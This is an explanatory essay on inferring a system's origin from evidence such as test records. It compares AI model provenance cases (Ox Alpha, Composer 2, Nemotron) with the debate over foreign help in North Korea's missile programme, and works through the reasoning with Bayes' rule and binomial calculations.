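# Inferring a system's hidden origin from its performance, and verifying where AI models were built

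## What it means to ask where a system came from

Attributing a system's origin means working out who developed it, what earlier system it derives from, and where it was physically produced. The task arises when a developer doesn't disclose this information, or when outsiders have reason to doubt the developer's account. Arms-control analysts have faced this task for decades with missiles, and software developers, regulators and corporate buyers now face it with artificial intelligence (AI) models.

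North Korea fielded its Hwasong 5, a 1980s missile of the Soviet Scud-B type, with only three known flight tests, according to 38 North's *Master Proliferator or Simple Front Company?* (2010). A new missile normally needs far more, because flights expose faults that engineers then have to correct. Analysts still disagree about whether such a short test record points to a foreign developer.

A strong AI model can appear in public without its developer's name. On 20 August 2026 a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a platform that passes its users' requests on to models from many companies. OpenRouter's page *Ox Alpha* attributed the model to a third party "who has chosen to remain anonymous during this preview". Anyone could use it for free and see how well it wrote software. Six days later the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, confirmed that Ox Alpha was its own GLM-5.3-Flash,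 according to News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026).

In both cases, outsiders have a performance record, a list of the system's observed tests or scores that includes its successes and failures. The missile analyst also has a test count, the number of tests an observer has seen before the system enters service or goes on sale. Missile flights are hard to hide, so a low count is somewhat informative. AI developers test in private and at little cost, and the public could not know how many versions of Ox Alpha had failed before 20 August.

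### Three questions of origin

Asking where a system came from can mean asking who developed it, what it was derived from, or where it was physically produced. For AI models, the answers often point to different origins, although they coincide for many products and people often treat them as one.

One example is Composer 2, a coding model released in March 2026 by Cursor, a company that sells an AI tool for programmers. Cursor's parent company is based in San Francisco, according to *Model Drop* (2026) in the newsletter handyai. Cursor's research team reports in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that it started from Kimi K2.5, a model by Moonshot AI of Beijing. The team trained it further, first on a large body of data made up mostly of code and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Cursor spread the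 processors for the main training job over three regions, and the machines that generated the model's practice attempts were in the United States and Europe. The developer is therefore American, the starting point is Chinese, and some of the computing took place in Europe. A firm in one country could also take a model from a second and do all of its further training on rented chips in a third.

Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees with finding the connection, while eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users who spotted references to Kimi. Cursor's Lee Robinson then said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base model. That figure is relevant to how much credit Cursor deserves, but Composer 2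 still descends from Kimi K2.5, however much training followed. Its successor, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi model and so shares that origin, even though handyai puts Cursor's own share of the computing at 85%.

A publisher's name is an equally poor guide to a model's descent. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, object to using a publisher's home country as shorthand for a model's origin. One of their catalogues lists 46 Nemotron models, all published by the American chip company Nvidia. Of these, 27 started from Qwen models made by the Chinese company Alibaba, 10 from Nvidia's own models and nine from Meta's Llama models.

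Chang and colleagues distinguish six categories of information about a model's supply chain: the organisations involved, the descent of its weights, its data, the influence of other models on its training, control over its operation, and its behaviour. The six do not include the place of training, which matters a great deal to governments that restrict chip exports. Control over a model's operation is separate from its origin. If a hospital runs a Chinese model on its own servers, the publisher cannot access the hospital's data or switch the model off.

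The three questions also clarify the disagreement in the missile case. If North Korea bought finished Scuds, the Soviet Union both developed and built them. If it acquired a licensed production line, a North Korean factory built a Soviet design. If it reverse engineered the missile by taking samples apart and working out how to copy them, North Korean engineers developed and built a missile derived from a Soviet one. The Arms Control Association's *Can a North Korean ICBM Be Prevented?* argues for purchase or licensed production. Lewis (2024), in *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program*, holds that the country reverse engineered Soviet rockets. Both sides accept the Soviet ancestry, so they disagree only about who developed the missile and where it was built.

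### How one AI model can derive from another

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which it learns in training and which determine how it behaves. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion of them. Weights are stored in ordinary files, so anyone who has the files can copy them perfectly, and many developers publish theirs for others to download.

This makes derivation much easier than with hardware. A company that downloads a model can train it further on new data, which shifts the weights somewhat and changes the model's behaviour. Engineers call this "fine-tuning" when it is short and aimed at particular tasks, and "continued pretraining" when it resembles the original training on a large body of text. The result is a derived model, meaning one made by altering another model's weights.

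Distillation passes abilities from one model to another without copying any weights. A developer collects the outputs of an existing model, the teacher, and trains a second model, the student, on them. The student can come to resemble the teacher closely even though its weights have a separate history. The developer may need only the ability to send the teacher questions.

Models also have a tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model processes. These units, called tokens, may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Tokenizers can divide the same sentence differently and often differ between model families, so a tokenizer is a useful clue to a model's family, though developers can easily reuse one from another family.

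The line between descent and mere resemblance is partly a matter of definition. The American technology company Cisco has published rules for drawing it, called the Model Provenance Constitution. Under these rules, two models are related only if a causal chain connects their trained weights. Further training, exact copying, merging and compression all count, as does distillation, although it passes no weights from teacher to student. A shared tokenizer, design or training data does not count, nor do equal benchmark scores. Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, for instance, have the same design and tokenizer, but Cisco treats them as independent because OpenLLaMA's developers trained it from scratch.

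The treatment of distillation is the debatable part. Chang and colleagues, who follow the same rules, note that formal distillation creates a relationship, but training on synthetic data (text that another model generated) does not by itself. The two practices can have similar effects, so anyone who reports that a model "derives from" another should specify whether they mean altered weights or imitated outputs.

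### Five kinds of evidence

To answer any of the three questions, an observer can use five kinds of evidence, which differ mainly in the access they require.

| Evidence | What the observer examines | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Successes, failures, scores, speed | A view of the tests or their published results |
| Traces in outputs | Habits of wording, error messages, the way the model splits text | The ability to send queries and read the answers |
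| The object itself | A model's weights, or a missile's parts | A copy of the files, or a missile to inspect |
| Records | Documentation, contracts, saved data from training | The developer's cooperation, or a leak |
| Physical location | Factories, data centres, chips | Inspection, or a reliable signal of where the equipment is |

Performance is the easiest evidence to obtain and usually the least specific, since many developers can reach the same result. City News Service's *StepFun Claims 'HungerG' Ahead of Flagship AI Model Launch* describes a model called HungerG that appeared in November 2026 without a named developer. Programmers debated its origin based on its response speed and reasoning efficiency, but several companies sell fast and efficient models. The debate ended only when StepFun, a Shanghai company, claimed the model.

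Traces in outputs can be more specific. Users examined Ox Alpha's tokenizer, error messages and some of its habits of expression, and their most popular guess was that it was closely related to Zhipu's GLM-5 series. *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (极客公园, 2026) reported this guess two days before Zhipu confirmed it. Tests that use only a model's answers to queries are called black-box tests.

A white-box test, by contrast, reads the model's weights or internal structure. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes one such tool, which compares two models' design data, tokenizers and learned weights to determine whether they share an origin. While Ox Alpha was anonymous, outsiders could run only black-box tests on it, because Z.ai did not publish the weights until the day it revealed the model's identity.

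With a missile, the corresponding step is to examine the hardware. The Arms Control Association points out that Scud-Bs exported by North Korea look identical to Russian ones. This is good evidence that the design is Soviet, but weaker evidence about who built the missiles, because a careful copy would look the same.

Records can in principle answer all three questions at once. The most demanding form is a training record, in which a developer offers the saved data, settings and intermediate weights of a training run as evidence of how it made a model. But records come from the party whose account is in doubt. Cursor, for example, disclosed Kimi K2.5 in its technical report but not in its launch announcement.

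Evidence of physical location is relevant to where a system was built and to little else. It is also easy to misread. News Anyway reports that Z.ai said all traffic from the Ox Alpha test ran on Chinese AI chips. That statement is about the chips used to answer users' requests. A company can train a model on one set of chips and serve it from another, so the statement doesn't establish which chips Z.ai used for training or where those chips were.

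### Weighing the evidence with Bayes' rule

Most of this evidence is a matter of degree. As Chang and colleagues put it, derivation either occurred or did not, whereas similarity is continuous and can fade as developers modify a model. An observer therefore needs a way to decide how far a given resemblance, or a given run of successful tests, should change their mind. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, provides one. For two competing explanations it reads:

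posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are an explanation's odds before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. The posterior odds are the explanation's odds after considering the evidence.

Suppose a grocer buys eggs from two farms. Hill Farm supplies 900 of every 1,000 boxes and Lake Farm supplies the other 100. One box has lost its label, and the grocer finds a cracked egg in it. From experience, the grocer knows that 5% of Hill Farm's boxes contain a cracked egg, compared with 30% of Lake Farm's. Which farm did the box come from?

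The prior odds in favour of Lake Farm are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is 30% divided by 5%, which is 6. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 6 to 9, or 2 to 3, which is a probability of 40%. Counting the boxes gives the same result, since out of 1,000 boxes, 30 from Lake Farm and 45 from Hill Farm will have a cracked egg, and 30 out of 75 is 40%.

The cracked egg is six times as probable if the box came from Lake Farm, yet the box more likely came from Hill Farm. The odds would be six to one in favour of Lake Farm only if the two farms had supplied equal numbers of boxes, but people often mistake the likelihood ratio for the odds.

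The example also shows what the rule assumes. The grocer's percentages come from a reference class, the group whose past record supplies the expected figures, which here is each farm's earlier deliveries. If Hill Farm has just hired a careless driver, the 5% is out of date and the calculation is wrong. If a third farm occasionally delivers as well, comparing only two farms will miss it. The grocer can multiply in a second piece of evidence at full strength only if it is independent of the first, given the farm. A second cracked egg in the same box does not contribute another factor of six, because a single bump in the road can break both.

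The odds also don't determine what anyone should do. Cisco's rules require reviewers to treat two models as independent whenever the evidence is ambiguous. Its reason is that wrongly finding descent can lead directly to a licensing accusation, while other checks may still catch a case of descent that reviewers miss.

Finally, the same evidence can have different likelihood ratios for different questions of origin. The resemblance between Ox Alpha's tokenizer and that of the GLM models, for example, counted strongly in favour of some connection with GLM, because an unrelated model would be unlikely to show it. But another firm that had downloaded a GLM model and trained it further would probably have kept the tokenizer. The likelihood ratio between Zhipu and such a firm was therefore close to 1, and the resemblance barely changed the odds. To distinguish between them, an observer had to rely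 on other information, such as Zhipu's anonymous test of an earlier GLM model that February, under the name Pony Alpha.

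## The case for foreign origin built on North Korea's missile tests

By 2010 North Korea had seven types of large missile or space rocket, yet outsiders had seen only about a dozen launches before 2009. Two German engineers, Robert Schmucker and Markus Schiller, concluded that somebody else had done most of the development. Schmucker, an aeronautics professor, had earlier inspected Iraq's weapons for the United Nations. In outline, Schmucker and Schiller (2010), in *The DPRK Missile Show*, argue that:

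1. A country cannot hide the launch of a large missile, so outsiders know roughly how many tests it has carried out.
2. Every new missile design needs many test flights before an army can rely on it.
3. A country cannot skip those flights by copying a foreign missile, because nobody can copy a missile without its manufacturing documents.
4. North Korea fielded or exported several types after about a dozen launches in total.
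5. North Korea therefore procured its missiles abroad, or at least built them with foreign help.

The conclusion is consistent with several arrangements. Some missiles might have come from old Soviet stocks, others might be leftover prototypes, and North Korean factories might have made simpler parts under Russian guidance. Schmucker and Schiller do not claim that the Russian government knew. Schmucker had gone further after a 1998 launch, when he suggested that a team of unemployed Russian scientists might be running the programme inside North Korea. US government analysts were sceptical. Arms Control Wonk's *Schmucker and Schiller on Nork Missiles* (2010) quotes a senior CIA official's reply: "Don't shortchange North Korea's indigenous capabilities."

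None of the five steps mentions Russia. A low test count can suggest that testing happened elsewhere, but not where. To identify the place, Schmucker and Schiller rely on markings, drawings and measurements, a separate kind of evidence with its own weaknesses.

The arms-control analyst Joshua Pollack had already offered other explanations for the small number of tests in Arms Control Wonk's *Why So Few Nodong Tests?* (2009). He was answering the idea that the Nodong, North Korea's medium-range missile, was an old Soviet weapon that nobody had seen before. He suggested that North Korea might have had more experience than people assumed, worked with familiar technology or accepted lower standards. Outsiders might also have missed some tests, and launches by the countries that bought the missile might have served as tests.

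### Scud B, Scud C and Nodong

The Scud B is a Soviet missile from the late 1950s that carries a one-tonne warhead about 300 km. Accounts of when North Korea obtained its first examples range from 1972 to 1983, and most name Egypt as the supplier. Schmucker and Schiller count three North Korean launches in 1984 and one in 1986. From 1987 North Korea delivered Scud Bs to Iran, which was then at war with Iraq. Schiller (2019), in *The Scope of Foreign Assistance to North Korea's Missile Program*, puts the delivery at 90 to 100 missiles and says Iran successfully fired at least 77 of them.

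Even the number of launches is uncertain. Schiller's later paper accepts three successes in April 1984 but treats three reported failures that September, and the 1986 launch, as unconfirmed, so the total could be anywhere from three to seven. Whatever the total, a country with no record of building missiles produced a reliable one almost at once.

The Scud C looks like the Scud B but flies about 500 km. North Korea launched one in 1990 and another in 1991, then exported the missile to Syria and Iran, which also fired it successfully. Schiller points out that the Soviet Union had flight-tested an improved Scud with the same range between 1964 and 1967. American officials were calling that missile the "Scud C" more than a decade before the North Korean version appeared.

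The Nodong resembles an enlarged Scud, 1.25 metres across instead of 0.88. American satellites saw one on a launch pad in May 1990, and later images showed scorch marks, presumably from an explosion. In May 1993 North Korea launched four missiles, one of them probably a Nodong. It flew 500 km, although Western analysts credited the missile with a range of 1,300 km. Delegations from Iran and Pakistan watched, according to the Arms Control Association, and both countries had the missile by 1998. The 1993 flight can't have taught the engineers much, because according to 38 North's 2010 essay the missile sent back no telemetry, the radioed measurements of temperature, acceleration and fuel use that engineers need to diagnose faults.

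### Could outsiders have missed tests?

This record gives some support to Pollack's suggestion that analysts miscounted. In 1990 launch-detection satellites detected nothing, and analysts inferred the Nodong's failure from burnt concrete. A missile that explodes on its pad can escape notice, while one that flies hundreds of kilometres probably can't.

Schmucker and Schiller's total is also inconsistent. They give "roughly a dozen" tests before 2009, but elsewhere they count about ten launches before the middle of 2006 and another six or seven on a single day that July. Even the higher count is far below what they think domestic development would require. They think even an experienced developer needs at least a dozen flights for each new type, so seven types would need more than 80. If North Korea had developed the missiles itself, outsiders would have had to miss most of a large test programme,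 not just a few failures.

Launches by partner countries could fill some of the gap. Pollack counts early Nodong flights in Iran and Pakistan as possible development tests, and notes that in 1998 the Rumsfeld Commission, a US panel on missile threats, had traced links between these countries' programmes. Schmucker and Schiller reply that all the Scud and Nodong launches in Syria, Iran and Pakistan together would still be too few, and that North Korea's other types never flew abroad. They add that Pakistan tested near Kashmir and Syria near the Israeli border, where a stray missile could have caused a catastrophe, so both countries must have trusted the design already.

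The dates are a bigger problem for the partner explanation. North Korea was discussing sales of the Nodong by 1991, but Iran's first flight came in 1998 and reportedly ended in an explosion after about 100 seconds. Such flights may have helped North Korea improve the missile later, but they can't explain why it was ready for sale so early. The partners may also have shared little. 38 North's *North Korea-Iran Missile Cooperation* (2016) draws on interviews with Russian and Ukrainian specialists who worked in Iran in the late 1990s. They described Iran's cooperation with North Korea as isolated, though the two countries probably exchanged some flight data.

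### How many tests did North Korea need?

Missile engineers save weight by making each part only just strong enough, so a small error in predicting the load on a part can destroy the missile. Simulations can't reveal a fault that nobody thought to simulate. One successful flight proves that the design works in principle, but not that the missile will work in winter, after years in storage, or when a new factory makes it. Schmucker and Schiller say that about half of early flights fail, even for experienced developers.

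Pollack gives three reasons why North Korea might have needed fewer flights than this. The first is experience, since it began its missile programme in the mid-1960s and cooperated with China in the 1970s. But China abandoned their joint missile project, the Dongfeng-61, after about a year, although North Korean students continued to train in China.

He also argues that the Nodong used familiar technology. If North Korea was already building Scud Bs by the late 1980s, a larger version was a reasonable next step. Schmucker and Schiller reject that premise because they think the Scud Bs were Soviet-made. Schiller asks how a country that never learned to build the Scud B could have developed the Scud C and the Nodong. Much of the disagreement about the later missiles therefore depends on whether North Korea built its own Scud Bs.

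The Nodong's design also fits poorly with a steady progression. The Scud C had thinner tank walls than the Scud B and a single wall separating fuel from oxidiser, both of which save weight. The Nodong, which supposedly came later, has neither improvement. Schiller takes this as a sign that the missile descends from an older Soviet design, possibly one that predates the Scud B.

Finally, North Korea may have been willing to field a missile after only a few flights. This would explain early deployment but not reliability. An army that accepts a barely tested missile should expect many failures in use, and Iran apparently had few with its Scud Bs. The explanation fits the Nodong better, since its only known success before export covered less than half its supposed range. Schmucker and Schiller treat the two missiles as one pattern, but the evidence for the Scud B is much stronger because Iran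 fired so many of them.

### Could North Korea have copied the Scud?

Most analysts once believed that North Korea reverse engineered the Scuds it got from Egypt. Copying would partly explain a low test count, since the Soviet Union had already found and fixed the design's faults. Schmucker and Schiller call such copying impossible, and Iraq failed when it tried to reproduce the Scud. Engineers can measure a finished part, but they can't always tell how the factory treated the metal, what tolerances it allowed or in what order it did the work.

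"Impossible" is too strong, though. According to the Arms Control Association, the Soviet Union spent five years copying Germany's V-2 missile, and China needed more than five years to copy two Soviet missiles. The copies flew, but they performed worse than the originals, even though both countries had production documents and help from foreign engineers. Schiller's 2019 paper makes the more defensible claim that nobody has copied a missile *quickly*.

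Whether North Korea worked quickly depends on when it got its first Scuds. If they arrived in 1983, it had four years before deliveries to Iran began, less time than the Soviet Union or China needed. If they arrived in 1976, it had eleven years, and the identical performance is then harder to explain than the speed, because even a copy developed slowly would probably fall short of the original.

The 2010 essay at 38 North takes a middle position, arguing that North Korea bought Russian production lines together with blueprints, specifications and instructions. Reproducing a production line is easier than reproducing a missile from samples, because the buyer knows what to make and can buy the machines. Such a purchase would also explain how North Korea could sell Iran a complete Nodong plant.

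The low test count is also a problem for the theory that the Soviets equipped a missile factory in North Korea. A new factory normally has to launch some of its own missiles to check its work, and outsiders saw very few such launches. The Arms Control Association reports this objection but still considers a licensed production line possible. If the test count is decisive, it suggests that North Korea received finished Soviet missiles rather than a factory.

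### Markings, drawings and measurements

The physical evidence doesn't depend on how many missiles North Korea launched. In 2002 the Spanish navy boarded the *So San*, a North Korean ship carrying Scuds to Yemen. Photographs of the missiles showed Cyrillic markings and other details identical to those on Soviet missiles. The serial numbers on the jet vanes, small steering surfaces in the engine's exhaust, also followed a Soviet practice of reusing numbers from the earlier Scud A.

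A copier has to reproduce whatever makes a missile fly, but has little reason to reproduce Russian lettering. Iraq's Scud parts differed visibly from the originals in colour, shape and material wherever the difference didn't matter. The markings are therefore good evidence against copying from samples. They are weaker evidence against a transferred production line, which might have come with the same labels and part numbers. They also come from one shipment, which could have contained old Soviet missiles even if North Korea had also learned to make its own.

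In 1999 Indian authorities searched another North Korean ship, the *Kuwolsan*, and found a Scud drawing that gave the exact nominal thrust of the Soviet engine. Schmucker and Schiller count this as evidence that the missiles were Soviet. But if the figure came from Soviet documents, North Korea may have had the material it supposedly lacked and needed to copy the missiles.

The most specific clue to the Nodong's origin comes from a Russian textbook for a rocket-production course in Iran. It includes a drawing of equipment for making an engine whose nozzle and throat (the narrow point through which the exhaust passes) have the same diameters as the Nodong's. This is strong evidence of a Russian connection but weaker evidence of who developed the engine first, because Iran acquired the Nodong in the same decade and the Russian teachers there could have based a lesson on it.

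The Nodong's shape also suggests a foreign origin. The nuclear version of the Scud B is 22 centimetres longer than the conventional version, and the Nodong has the proportions of the nuclear version, which North Korea is not known to have possessed. The Arms Control Association repeats this observation but credits it to Schmucker and Schiller, so it isn't independent support.

Russian engineers may also have helped. About ten people from the Makeyev design bureau, which developed the Scud B, appear to have visited North Korea in the spring of 1992, and Russian authorities stopped about 60 more from leaving that October. But the Nodong was already on a launch pad in 1990, so these engineers can't have designed it in North Korea unless they or their colleagues had made earlier, unreported trips.

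In 2019 Schiller was more cautious about the Nodong than he and Schmucker had been in 2010. He still saw serious signs of a Soviet design from the 1950s or 1960s, but called the missile's origin a mystery. North Korea might have received old missiles, new ones from an old Russian production line, or engines and guidance systems that it fitted into its own missile bodies.

### The "Bluff" hypothesis

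Schiller tried to compare the competing explanations systematically in *Characterizing the North Korean nuclear missile threat* (2012), published by the American research institute RAND. He set out five hypotheses about the programme's origins, sophistication and scale, and checked each for inconsistencies with the available data. He preferred the one he called "Bluff", which holds that the programme's main purpose is political and that North Korea cares more about making other countries believe in a serious missile threat than about having missiles ready for war.

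The "bluff" hypothesis had the lowest inconsistency score, according to a passage that Arms Control Wonk (2013) quotes from the study. Under this hypothesis, North Korea launched proven Soviet or Russian missiles to make its programme look capable, and may never have tested one it made itself. It might still make missiles, but they would be unreliable and inaccurate.

The lowest inconsistency score identifies the listed explanation that conflicts least with the evidence, but doesn't give the probability that it is true. A flexible hypothesis also has an advantage, because it can fit many different observations. If North Korea is bluffing, a successful launch can be a Russian missile, a missing test can mean that the engineers had nothing to test, and a parade of crude mock-ups is what one would expect. A hypothesis that requires a working factory would conflict with the evidence more easily.

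The study did support one risky prediction. Schiller doubted that North Korea had any working missiles based on the SS-N-6, a Soviet submarine missile. US Air Force intelligence had reported that one such missile, which outsiders called the Musudan, was deployed, but it had not yet flown.

### The launches after 2014

North Korea then began to test far more often. Schiller counts 30 launches of Scud-sized or larger rockets on ten days between April 1984 and January 2014. From February 2014 to the end of 2018, he counts 64 launches on 41 days. Many of these were older Scuds and Nodongs, but some were new designs that failed publicly.

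38 North's *Why a Formal End to North Korean Missile Testing Makes Sense* gives the record of the main liquid-fuelled rockets:

| Rocket | Purpose | Launches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unha type | Satellite launcher | 5, in 2006–2016 | Three failures, then two that reached orbit |
| Musudan | Intermediate-range missile | Up to 8, in 2016 | One success |
| Hwasong-12 | Intermediate-range missile | 6, in 2017 | Three failures, then three apparent successes |
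| Hwasong-14 | Intercontinental missile | 2, in 2017 | Two apparent successes |
| Hwasong-15 | Intercontinental missile | 1, in 2017 | One apparent success |

The Musudan's record supports both sides. Its failures support Schmucker and Schiller's view that a missile without a test programme won't work reliably, as well as the doubts Schiller raised in 2012. But if the reports of its deployment were right, North Korea was willing to field a missile that had never flown, as Pollack had suggested. In that case, early deployment is poor evidence of foreign testing. Reliable performance after few tests is much better evidence, but only some of North Korea's missiles have performed that way.

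The Musudan also shows a weakness in how Schiller uses the test record. In 2010 he and Schmucker included the missile, under another name, among those that North Korea had procured. By 2019 he thought it might be the country's only original missile, because he counted one success in nine attempts, which is what he would expect from a first batch of prototypes. It is reasonable to revise a view after new tests, but if successes indicate foreign missiles and failures indicate domestic ones, no launch can count against the theory. Schiller also remarks that it looks as if someone had told Kim Jong Un that nobody would take his programme seriously without frequent launches and occasional failures. If so, the failures needn't indicate domestic development.

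The Unha rockets are more consistent with real domestic work. South Korea recovered the first stage of one from the sea in December 2012 and found parts from Britain, Switzerland, the United States, China and the former Soviet Union, including pieces of dismantled Scuds. Schiller thinks the Unha programme may have been the first that North Korea ran itself, with foreign advice and components. He finds it odd that a country that supposedly mastered the Scud and Nodong within a few years then struggled for so long with its own rocket.

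North Korea's Hwasong-12 failed three times and then succeeded three times, which is how a developer's record usually looks as its engineers correct faults. The pattern suggests that somebody was learning, but it doesn't establish who made the engine, because engineers also have to learn how to fit a purchased engine into a new missile.

The Hwasong-14 and Hwasong-15 are harder to explain, since both appeared to work from the first flight. 38 North cautions that outsiders don't know whether they met their specifications. North Korea fired them almost straight up, which stresses a missile differently than a normal trajectory does, and apparently had no ships near the impact area to collect data. At least one re-entry vehicle, the part that protects the warhead on its way down, may have broken up. These doubts matter a great deal for whether the missiles could deliver a weapon, but less for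 where they came from, because the main engines evidently worked.

The Hwasong-14 was also partly based on earlier technology. Its first stage used the same type of engine as the Hwasong-12, which had flown successfully two months earlier, in May 2017. Counting the Hwasong-14's flights as the start of a separate programme makes its quick success look more surprising than it was. Schiller is also suspicious because the two missiles have different diameters and tank layouts. A single team would have saved work by reusing more of the first design, so he suggests that both missiles may have been complete before they reached North Korea. He adds that confirming this would require more information.

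### The dispute over the 2017 engine

Michael Elleman, a missile specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, had co-written the Arms Control Association's article on the Scuds. In August 2017 he argued in *The secret to North Korea's ICBM success* that North Korea had acquired the new engine abroad. He wrote that no other country had moved from medium-range to intercontinental missiles so fast. He calculated a thrust of 48 tonnes from images of the launches and assigned the engine to the RD-250 family, which the Soviet Union had developed for its own intercontinental missiles in the 1960s.

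Elleman also suggested how North Korea could have obtained the engines. A few unhappy employees or badly paid guards at a storage site in the former Soviet Union could have stolen several dozen and sold them to smugglers. The engines are less than two metres tall, so a train could have carried them through Russia to North Korea. Space War's *NKorean missiles based on motor from ex-Soviet plant* also reports that he said he was not accusing the Ukrainian government, nor necessarily the executives of Yuzhnoye, the Ukrainian rocket company.

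*The New York Times* reported the study and said that classified American assessments agreed with it. US officials contradicted this within a day or so. "We judge they have the ability to produce the engines themselves," one intelligence official told Reuters, according to RFE/RL's *North Korea Makes Own Rocket Engines, Does Not Need Ukraine Technology*. UNIAN's *N. Korea likely can make missile engines without imports* noted that the officials did not disclose the basis for their judgement. Outsiders therefore could not weigh it against Elleman's photographs.

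The officials disagreed with Elleman less than the headlines suggested. The Diplomat's *North Korea's New High-Performance Missile Engines Likely Weren't Made in Russia* (2017) reports that US intelligence also placed the engine in the RD-250 family and put its thrust at 48 tonnes. US intelligence had not concluded that Russian or Ukrainian organisations sold or transferred engines. Parts of the intelligence community thought North Korea could probably make such an engine, but they had not determined whether it was already doing so, or doing so alone, and the ability to make an engine is not evidence that North Korea made a particular one.

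One of The Diplomat's sources said that if North Korea had developed the engine itself, it had probably done so with Iran. The US Treasury had stated in January 2016 that Iranian technicians had travelled to North Korea to work on an 80-ton rocket booster. In September of that year, North Korea announced a ground test of an engine with 80 tons of thrust.

Yuzhnoye denied any involvement and called the reports false. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's rocket engine producer* (2017), the company also said it believed North Korea had received outside help, and offered to help the United States find out from whom. A company under suspicion has an interest in blaming others, so its statements are weak evidence on their own. CSIS's *Analyst Links North Korean Missile Engines with Ukrainian Plant* records that several independent missile experts were also sceptical of the black-market account.

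RussianSpaceWeb's *The RD-250 engine at the center of an international storm* gives a technical reason to doubt that know-how from Ukraine could explain North Korea's sudden progress. The Soviet RD-250 had two combustion chambers fed by one pump, whereas the engine on the Hwasong-12 and Hwasong-14 had one chamber, and reproducing and redesigning such an engine would take an enormous effort. But somebody did redesign it, so theft alone explains the progress only if the single-chamber version already existed in a warehouse. Otherwise the thieves supplied a starting point, and engineers in North Korea or elsewhere still had to do most of the work.

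Schiller's 2019 paper makes another argument from test counts. The Soviet Union fired the RD-250 engine on the ground 1,860 times over six years, while outsiders know of only two such firings in North Korea, in September 2016 and March 2017. Schiller accepts that ground tests attract less publicity than flights and that a few may have gone unreported. But he thinks satellites would have detected several hundred, and he concludes that North Korea must have received engines that somebody else had developed and built.

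The argument from ground tests is weaker than the one from missile flights, because ground tests are easier to miss and a team that starts with a mature engine doesn't need to repeat all of its earlier firings. Still, the large gap between two tests and several hundred supports the view that North Korea began with somebody else's well-tested design. It is less useful for deciding whether a North Korean factory then made the engines.

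### What analysts still dispute

The idea of a largely domestic programme has kept strong support since 2019. Lewis wrote in 2010 that Schmucker and Schiller's case had moved him from scepticism to interest, but in 2024 he held that North Korea reverse engineered Soviet rockets. In his later account, the Egyptian Scuds were part of a wider arrangement in which North Korea helped Egypt produce and maintain Soviet-supplied missiles after Moscow stopped assisting the Egyptians. If so, North Korean engineers may have had more practice and more access to technical knowledge than a few men with one dismantled missile would have had.

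*North Korea Missile Overview*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, describes a programme that depended on foreign help at first but has since become "almost completely indigenous in materials and expertise". This is compatible with much of what Schiller wrote about the 1980s, because a country can buy its first missiles and learn to build later ones. Schiller accepts that the greater number of failures after 2014 might reflect more domestic development, though he thinks the missiles that worked straight away still need another explanation.

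Analysts broadly agree that the 2017 engine, like the Scuds, has Soviet ancestry. They have not settled whether North Korea manufactured the Scuds it exported, whether the Nodong existed as a Soviet project before 1990, or who turned the RD-250 into a single-chamber engine. The test record alone is unlikely to resolve any of these questions, because a purchased missile and a well-made copy could fly equally well. Factory records or a close examination of the engines' metal and parts would be more informative.

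## What a run of successes says about origin

Suppose a country that has never built missiles launches a new missile three times, it works every time, and outsiders see no other tests. Schmucker and Schiller took short, successful records as a sign of foreign development. Bayes' rule can quantify that argument, which requires estimating how often a domestic developer and a foreign supplier would each produce the same three results.

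### Three successes in three tests

The simplest model treats every launch as a toss of the same weighted coin. The chance of success stays constant, and one result has no effect on the next. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, which also licenses rocket launches, notes that all accepted methods of estimating a rocket's failure probability make this assumption, although it is never exactly true. If the chance of success is p, the binomial formula gives the probability of k successes in n tests:

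P(k successes in n tests) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of orders in which the successes and failures could have occurred. It is the same under every explanation, so it cancels out of a likelihood ratio. For three successes in three tests, the likelihood under each explanation is p³.

The calculation needs two success rates. For a new design, one can use Michael Elleman's review for 38 North of early American and Soviet long-range missiles, which succeeded on average in 61% of their first 20 tests and 74% of the second ten. That is 12.2 successes in all and 7.4 in the second ten, which leaves 4.8 in the first ten, a rate of 48%. The rate for a mature missile bought abroad can reasonably be set at 90%, but this is an assumption.

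A new design would succeed three times in a row with probability 0.48³, or 0.111, and a mature missile with probability 0.9³, or 0.729. The likelihood ratio is 0.729 divided by 0.111, or 6.6. If the analyst initially put the odds of a foreign purchase at 1 to 9 (a 10% chance), the posterior odds are 6.6 to 9 (about 42%), so domestic development is still more likely.

The assumed 90% has a limited effect on the answer. If the mature missile worked only 80% of the time, perhaps because it had spent years in storage, the answer would be 34%. If it never failed, the likelihood ratio would be 1 divided by 0.111, or 9, and the answer would be 50%. So an analyst who starts at 10% and accepts the 48% figure can't get past even odds with three tests, however reliable the foreign missile is.

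The calculation also compares a new design with a mature one, which isn't quite the same as comparing a domestic missile with a foreign one. 38 North's *Reliability is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes the KN-02, a short-range North Korean missile reportedly deployed between 2006 and 2008, if not earlier. Flight tests apparently began only in 2013, and all 20 launches from then until the article's publication apparently succeeded. At a 48% success rate, the chance of 20 straight successes is about four in ten million. The record therefore rules out an ordinary new design at the start of its testing, but either a foreign developer or a domestic one with years of unseen tests would explain it.

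### What three flawless tests show about reliability

Quality engineers have a standard rule for tests without failures, the success-run theorem. A product with reliability R passes n independent tests in a row with probability Rⁿ. Setting that equal to 1 − C, where C is the desired level of confidence, gives the number of flawless tests needed:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

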